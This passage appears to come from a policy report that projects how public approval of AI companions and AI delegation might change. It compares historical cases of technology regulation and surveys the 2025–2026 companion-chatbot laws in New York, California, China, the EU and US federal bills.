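Argument advantage provides a rough check that doesn't require past polls on AI. Starting from 35%, an advantage of 0.2 for the approving side would raise approval to about 47% in ten years, and an equal disadvantage would lower it to 25%. Those figures are close to the fast scenario and the long reversal, respectively. It isn't obvious which side would have the advantage, since supporters can say AI companions relieve loneliness and critics can say they worsen it. Both arguments are about harm, a kind of argument that liberals and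 conservatives both accept.

### The assumption that matters most

Most of the spread comes from within-cohort change. The table below varies one assumption at a time and otherwise keeps turnover at 1.5%, the gap at 25 points and within-cohort change at zero.

| Assumption | Range | Rise in approval after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover | 1% to 2% a year | 5 to 10 points |
| Gap between new adults and people who die | 12 to 25 points | 3.6 to 7.5 points |
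| Within-cohort change | 0 to 0.9 points a year | 7.5 to 25.5 points |

Within-cohort change is also the hardest to predict. In Davis's data from the 1970s and 1980s, the effects of cohort replacement on each question were similar from one period to the next, with correlations close to 0.8. Shifts within cohorts were erratic, and answers that became more conservative in the late 1970s tended to move back afterwards.

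The assumed age gap may also be too large, at least for the United States. In Pew's June 2026 survey, adults under 30 were 12 points more likely than those over 65 to say that chatbots help lonely people, but also 17 points more likely to say that chatbots hurt them. At 1.5% annual turnover, generational replacement would raise the share who say chatbots help by about 0.2 points a year and the share who say they hurt by about 0.3.

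Generational replacement would hardly change attitudes toward delegation to AI. In YouGov's January 2026 survey, the share saying that AI should be allowed to provide medical information was only five points higher among adults under 30 than among those over 65. With a gap that small, replacement would move the average by 1.5 points in 20 years, so almost any large change would have to come from adults changing their minds.

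### Young people or people born recently?

Replacement changes average opinion only if people keep their views as they age. If people in their twenties like the idea of AI companions because they are young, and like it less by 55, the same 25-point gap would exist in every generation and average opinion would not change. If half of the gap came from age, replacement would add about 0.2 points a year instead of 0.4.

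Forecasters have also made the opposite mistake. In 1955 the sociologist Samuel Stouffer found that older Americans were less willing to let communists and atheists speak in public than younger Americans with the same education. He attributed this difference to ageing, and predicted that rising education would make the country more tolerant but that ageing might hold this back. Davis (2011) describes his choice of explanation as a gamble that he lost. The older people were less tolerant mainly because of when they had grown up, and tolerance increased as they died.

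Most differences in attitudes between young and old seem to be of this kind. Davis found that 36 of 43 GSS attitudes varied with age. On 35 of those, people of the same age gave different answers in the 1970s and the 2000s, which should not happen if age alone determines their answers.

Interest in sex and romance does depend on age, however. In 1989–1990, 77% of Americans aged 25 to 29 had sex at least two or three times a month, compared with 30% of those aged 65 to 69. About twenty years later, the figures were 80% and 29%. A forecaster who had attributed the original gap to differences between cohorts would have expected far more sexually active older people in later decades. Demand for AI romance could follow the same age pattern, and people may judge it more kindly at the ages when they are most likely to want it.

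The six-market survey gives another reason for caution, because the youngest group was not consistently more hopeful than the next one up. Dawn reports that 48% of people aged 18 to 24 and 47% of those aged 25 to 34 expected a benefit for emotional support. For deeper connection and sexual wellbeing, the figures were 32% and 38%. That gap may reflect life stage, or enthusiasm may already have peaked with people born in the 1990s. The survey was run only once, so it can't show which explanation is right.

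### Does the past still apply?

All the speeds in the projection come from periods when technology changed more slowly than some people now expect it to. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless there is a major deliberate slowdown. The group puts the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

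In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also expect capabilities to improve quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the technology can do.

Both could be right about norms, because an AI could surpass every expert while approval of AI romance rose by a point a year. Cohort replacement depends on births and deaths, so faster AI progress would not change its speed much, at least for a while. Faster progress would mainly affect how attitudes change within cohorts, and could move them in either direction. A much better companion might win over people who find today's chatbots hollow, but mass unemployment or a serious accident might turn the same people against all AI. Rapid progress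 is therefore a reason to widen the projected range at both ends, not to assume that approval will come sooner.

The record of American opinion favours Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan. Of the attitudes Rosenfeld measured from 1972 to 2016, 95% moved by less than a point a year, even though the personal computer, the internet and the smartphone all arrived in that period. An obvious objection is that none of those inventions could hold a conversation or be someone's partner. Few of the questions were about the technologies themselves, so the record shows that most opinions stay stable during technological change but is weaker evidence about opinions of the technology.

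Their argument also applies more strongly to delegation than to companionship. Before a hospital lets AI choose treatments, it has to change its procedures, train staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. Someone who wants an AI companion needs only a phone. The human obstacle to companionship is what friends and family will think, and such views have sometimes changed within a few years.

The historical range therefore seems a sensible default for the next five years but a much less reliable one for 2046. Faster change would soon show up in polls. A rise or fall of more than 2 points a year for a decade would exceed even the growth in support for same-sex marriage, which averaged 1.76 points a year in the GSS from 1988 to 2016.

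### What to measure every year

Better data would narrow the projection more than a better formula would. Most of the necessary questions could go into one annual survey:

- Whether particular uses are acceptable, always in the same words. Examples are a lonely adult who talks to an AI every evening, a married person who has an AI romance, and an AI that moves someone's savings without asking. Answers about "AI" in general could hide opposite trends.
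- What respondents think most other people would say. If they underestimate how many others approve, a sudden shift is more likely than the trend suggests.
- Whether they use AI in these ways themselves, which would show whether approval follows use or comes first.
- Which arguments people could use for and against each practice. This would supply the argument advantage, which no one seems to have measured for AI companions.

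Interviewers should ask some of the same people these questions each year to see who has changed their mind. People now between about 35 and 54 are the most informative to follow for separating the effects of age and cohort, because in the six-market survey, hopes for emotional support hardly differed between the two youngest groups and fell in the older ones. If today's 45-year-olds still hold their present views at 55, the gap between age groups is more likely to reflect when people were born.

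AI companions will also change. In each poll, pollsters could give a random half of respondents a fixed description of a 2026 chatbot and ask the other half about the AI companions then on sale. If approval rose only in the second group, people would be responding to a better product, and their standards might not have changed.

Sample size determines how soon surveys could distinguish the fast scenario from replacement alone. With 1,000 people in each survey and approval near 35%, the 95% margin of error on a change between two years is about 4 points. Approval rises 0.9 points a year faster in the fast scenario, so telling the two apart would take nearly five years. With 5,000 people, about as many as Pew interviewed in February 2026, the margin falls to about 2 points and the wait to roughly two years. Weighting the responses would widen the margins and lengthen both waits.

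## When to regulate: lessons for AI companions and delegation

New York began regulating AI companions in November 2025, about three years after ChatGPT's release. Lawmakers who act that early lack the data they would like. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A government can easily change the course of a technology while it is new, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies, customers and habits depend on the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that people can easily reverse if they turn out to be wrong.

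AI companions fit this dilemma only partly. OpenAI replaced the model behind many AI relationships in August 2025, which shows that a widely used product can still be easy to change if one company runs it. The change mostly hurt people who were attached to the old model. But no company can recall a model that anyone can download.

Ignorance may also last longer than Collingridge supposed, because the product can change before anyone finishes studying it. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told MLex (2026) that he didn't want to publish a report on "an industry that basically doesn't bear the shape that it bore" when his study began.

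### Acting early, waiting and setting a deadline

The best example of acting early is thalidomide. When a company applied to market this sedative in the United States in 1960, the law already required the FDA to clear new drugs before sale. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for more safety data, and the drug never went on general sale there. In countries that had allowed it, mothers who had taken it gave birth to thousands of children with malformed limbs. But caution can also harm people, and they are harder to count. Fear of another thalidomide helped keep the contraceptive pill off the Japanese market until 1999.

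British IVF is a good example of waiting to regulate. In 1985 the House of Commons gave initial approval, by a large majority, to a bill that would have banned research on embryos, but the bill ran out of time. Five years later Parliament permitted the research under licence. Waiting gave members time to change their minds. It was also fairly safe, because only a few clinics offered IVF and a doctor was responsible for each patient. Chatbots reach hundreds of millions of people with no doctor involved, so a few years of waiting could expose far more people to harm.

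A legislature can also act early and set a date to reconsider. In 1965 the British Parliament suspended the death penalty for murder for five years, though most of the public opposed this. The suspension would have lapsed in 1970, but both houses voted in December 1969 to make it permanent. A deadline can also force a vote without making legislators reconsider. Since 1996 Congress has used a clause in an annual spending bill to bar federal funding for research that destroys embryos. The clause expires with each bill, and Congress has renewed it every year.

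For AI companions, a deadline seems better than either alternative, because the harms are uncertain and the products change quickly. But it helps only if the legislature has better evidence at the second vote than at the first.

### The law in late 2026

The main rules already in force differ in whom they protect and in whether anyone has to review them.

| Rule | In force | Main duty | Who is protected | Review or expiry |
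|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, AI companion law | November 2025 | Respond to signs of suicide or self-harm; remind users that they are talking to AI | All users | None |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Similar, with limits on sexual content for minors | All users, with extra duties for known minors | None, but yearly reports from July 2027 |
| China, measures on human-like AI | 15 July 2026 | Limit harmful emotional interaction | The public, especially minors | "Interim" by title |
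| EU, ban on "nudification" | 2 December 2026 | Do not sell or use AI that makes intimate images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | People depicted, and children | Yearly review of the list of bans |

New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) makes it unlawful to provide an AI companion without a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to a crisis service. Providers must also remind users, at the start of each interaction and at least every three hours, that they are talking to AI. According to the law firm Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but users cannot sue under the law.

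Californians do have that right if a company's breach injures them. The governor signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) on 13 October 2025. The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarises the bill's definition of a companion chatbot as a system "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and sustaining a relationship across several interactions, with some exemptions. The definition depends on what a chatbot can do rather than how the company sells it, which matters because far more people use ChatGPT for companionship than use specialised apps. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must suggest a break at least every three hours and take measures against sexually explicit images, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims' *California companion chatbot bill*.

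At the federal level, the FTC is studying the industry and Congress is debating bills. On 11 September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test companion chatbots for safety and limit the chatbots' effects on children. *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025) lists all seven. In the orders, the FTC neither accuses the companies of wrongdoing nor sets a safety standard. As of June 2026, it had not published its findings.

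The strictest federal bill is the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for everyone under 18. It would also make it a crime for a company's chatbot to engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or to solicit self-harm. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). In August another Senate committee approved a package that would require "family accounts" that let parents manage a child's use of chatbots (Birnbaum, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*, 2026).

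In June the House passed its own online safety package by 267 to 117, without the general duty of care that senators wanted (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). In mid-November senators still hoped to attach some online safety measures to the annual defence bill (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*).

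Federal law could also override state AI laws. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the White House was negotiating to block state AI laws in return for passing federal online safety laws. By then, at least seven states had restricted how chatbots interact with minors.

China moved from a draft to binding rules in under seven months. The December 2025 draft responded partly to fears of "AI companion addiction", according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. The final measures apply to services offered to the public that simulate human personality in continuous emotional interaction. Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) reports that these services must not give minors content that could encourage unsafe behaviour,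 trigger extreme emotional responses or promote harmful habits.

The EU has required chatbots to tell users that they are dealing with AI since 2 August 2026. It also quickly agreed to ban "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, after Elon Musk's chatbot Grok produced such images. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban. The Council, which represents the member states, added it in March 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and Parliament backed a similar prohibition. Comments published by the Council of the EU (2026) show that Ireland supported adding a ban but wanted it drafted carefully to avoid unintended consequences.

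Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. The Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading on their services. A day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge enforcement, but the ban alone evidently didn't make most of these sites inaccessible.

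### Who answers for an AI agent?

Much of the law on delegation to AI is older than today's AI agents. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every American state has adopted, recognises contracts that two "electronic agents" form even if no person has reviewed the terms. If someone tells an AI to book a flight and it buys a non-refundable ticket, the contract can therefore bind them. A human agent who exceeds their authority may be personally liable, but software has no legal personality or money of its own, so the loss falls on the user, the developer or the business on the other side.

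Courts can often use ordinary rules to decide who is responsible for an AI system's mistakes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia made the airline compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 goes further by treating software as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It covers physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, so it may matter for AI companions too. It does not cover purely financial loss, such as savings lost through an AI agent's bad investments.

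Consent rules mainly protect people who are subject to a machine's decisions. Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has restricted fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, unless the person explicitly consents or another exception applies. The EU's AI Act adds duties such as human oversight for high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring. Legislators have postponed those duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that objects to the delay of important safeguards. One reason for the delay is that technical standards were late, according to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). China's recent rules also address AI agents, on which its earlier regulations gave little guidance,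 according to IAPP's *China's new AI rules*.

None of these Western rules settles how specific a user's permission must be. In Köbis and colleagues' experiments, people cheated more when they could give a machine a vague goal, and explicit prohibitions reduced the cheating. This is some evidence for requiring specific permission before an AI moves money or signs a declaration, though such a rule would remove part of the convenience that makes people delegate.

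### Rules before approval

The first American law on AI companions came sooner after the practice began than the corresponding laws on contraception or IVF.

| | Contraception, United States | IVF, Britain | AI companions, New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Families shrinking from 1800 | First birth, 1978 | ChatGPT released, 2022 |
| First major law | Ban on posting contraceptives, 1873 | Licensing, 1990 | Safety duties, 2025 |
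| Years between them | 73 | 12 | 3 |

The last lag would be about eight years if measured from the 2017 release of Replika, a companion app. With either starting date, lawmakers acted while use was still limited. Three months after New York's law took effect, 4% of American adults told Pew that they used chatbots for companionship. In June 2026, twice as many adults thought chatbots hurt lonely people as thought chatbots helped them.

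AI companions lack the broad approval that IVF had from the start, but they also face no general ban like those that held back contraception. New York and California let adults have them on certain conditions, so neither state needs to change its law if public opinion becomes more favorable. A legal framework might make companions more respectable, as legal access may have done for the pill.

The GUARD Act would bar minors from chatbots designed to provide emotional support. About a third of Americans aged 9 to 17 have discussed feelings or personal problems with AI. The bill resembles the earlier regulation of contraception, which American courts and legislatures accepted first for married couples, then for single adults, and argued about longest for minors. Acceptance of AI companions could easily follow the same order.

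### Which rules aged badly?

Bans on contraception based on a contested moral view held up worst over time. Most American couples ignored them, and courts or legislatures eventually removed them in the United States, Ireland and France.

The EU's ban also concerns sex, but it covers intimate images that the person depicted hasn't agreed to, whereas Comstock's law covered objects considered obscene. The regulation's preamble excludes images that don't depict an identifiable person and images to which the person has explicitly consented, so an adult can still use AI to make erotic pictures of an invented character. People can support the ban whether they see nothing wrong with pornography or think all of it is wrong.

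Other cases don't fit the distinction between harm and morality as neatly. Japanese officials justified keeping out the pill partly on grounds of harm, such as the spread of HIV, and that policy also looks bad in hindsight. Britain's 14-day limit on research embryos reflects a contested view of what an embryo is, yet it has lasted since 1990. It restricts a small number of licensed researchers and doesn't stop couples from having children. The clearest failures were bans that tried to stop large numbers of ordinary people from doing something in private. People may also remember surviving moral rules as protections against harm, which makes moral rules as a whole look worse than they were.

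It may be more useful to distinguish rules that evidence could change from those it could not. If crisis referrals were found to discourage suicidal users from seeking help, supporters of New York's law would have a reason to rewrite it. The GUARD Act contains both kinds of rule. Its penalties for sexual conduct with minors address a recognised harm, while its ban on companions for minors assumes that emotional support from a machine is bad for children in general. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) argues that companions can also serve minors as therapists, tutors or coaches. Ferguson told MLex that lawmakers need empirical evidence because the debate revolves around anecdotes and prominent incidents (Miller and Swift (2026), in *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*). Without that evidence, a complete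 ban is partly a judgement about what childhood should be like.

### Age limits and parental controls

Age limits worked to some extent for the pill, since young single women were less likely to have taken it in states that required parental consent. But those women could only get the pill through a doctor. Chatbot companies mostly ask for a date of birth, and many children below the official minimum age use chatbots anyway. An effective limit would require proper age checks for adults as well as children.

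Those checks are the main point of dispute. Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that age verification and blanket bans are ineffective, and prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Civil liberties and privacy groups also object to the GUARD Act's broad wording, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors*. The bill's supporters include parents whose children died or harmed themselves after using chatbots.

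Parental controls have opponents too. Mullin (2026) argues against another federal bill in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Parental oversight might also deter the teenagers who most want privacy, such as those who would tell a chatbot something they hide from their families.

### Reminders and labels

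Disclosure is easy to implement and few people oppose it outright, but it probably won't do much about attachment. People on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI already know that their boyfriends are AI. A reminder every three hours may help someone who has lost track of time or is confused. In a 2026 letter to the FTC (*Scott Gillibrand Letter to FTC re AI Chatbots*), US senators Scott and Gillibrand warned of the risks to older adults, whose memory and judgement may be declining.

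A warning can also advertise a product, as Enovid's warning that it prevented ovulation may have done. A label reading "this chatbot may form an emotional bond with you" could likewise attract a lonely person.

Disclosure matters more in delegation, since the recipient of a message may not know that an AI wrote it. But Reif and colleagues found that people think less of colleagues who use AI. Requiring workers to disclose AI use would therefore hurt the reputations of honest workers and give others a reason to lie.

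### Expiry dates and standing commissions

The Comstock Act is a strong argument for sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. Because the Act never expired, an attorney general might revive its ban on mailing abortion drugs 153 years after it passed, without a vote in Congress. In Connecticut, reformers spent 42 years trying to get the legislature to repeal a ban on contraception. With sunset clauses, supporters of these laws would have had to win votes to keep them.

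Sunset clauses can also end good rules. A deadlocked Congress could let protections for suicidal users lapse even if most members supported them. A mandatory review, such as the EU's yearly assessment of its list of banned practices, avoids that risk but puts less pressure on lawmakers to act. Sunset clauses therefore seem best suited to bans on what adults do in private, and mandatory reviews to basic safety duties.

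Britain's licensing authority for IVF shows how a standing commission can apply broad principles to new techniques without waiting for Parliament each time. In the United States, by contrast, the federal ethics board that had approved IVF research in principle lapsed in 1980. Government rules still required the board to review each project, so the government could not fund any. A commission needs a secure budget and a default rule in case it stops meeting.

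Something similar is appearing in China, where organisations doing ethically risky AI work must set up ethics committees. Outside experts must also review some high-risk projects that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health, according to Latham & Watkins. Committees inside companies have a conflict of interest, which an independent authority would largely avoid.

### Making companies share data

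Requiring companies to give access to their data would do most to reduce the regulators' ignorance described in Collingridge's dilemma. From July 2027, companies must tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals their chatbots made in the previous year, and the office will publish the data without personal details. The count is hard to interpret. If one company reports 50,000 referrals and another 5,000, the first may have ten times as many users, a higher share of users in distress, or a more sensitive system for detecting crises.

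An earlier version of the bill would have produced more information. It required companies to report how often a chatbot itself brought up suicide and to undergo regular independent audits, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Legislators removed both requirements before the bill passed. An industry coalition led by TechNet had opposed the bill, while Common Sense Media and California's paediatricians had supported the stronger version.

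These conversations are among the most private data companies hold, so companies can fairly object to sharing them. Regulators can learn a good deal without reading them, for example from the number of users in each age group, how long they talk and how often safeguards fail in tests. Researchers would also need the same measures each year and a record of every major model change. Otherwise they could not tell whether crisis referrals fell because users were safer or because the company had changed its detector.
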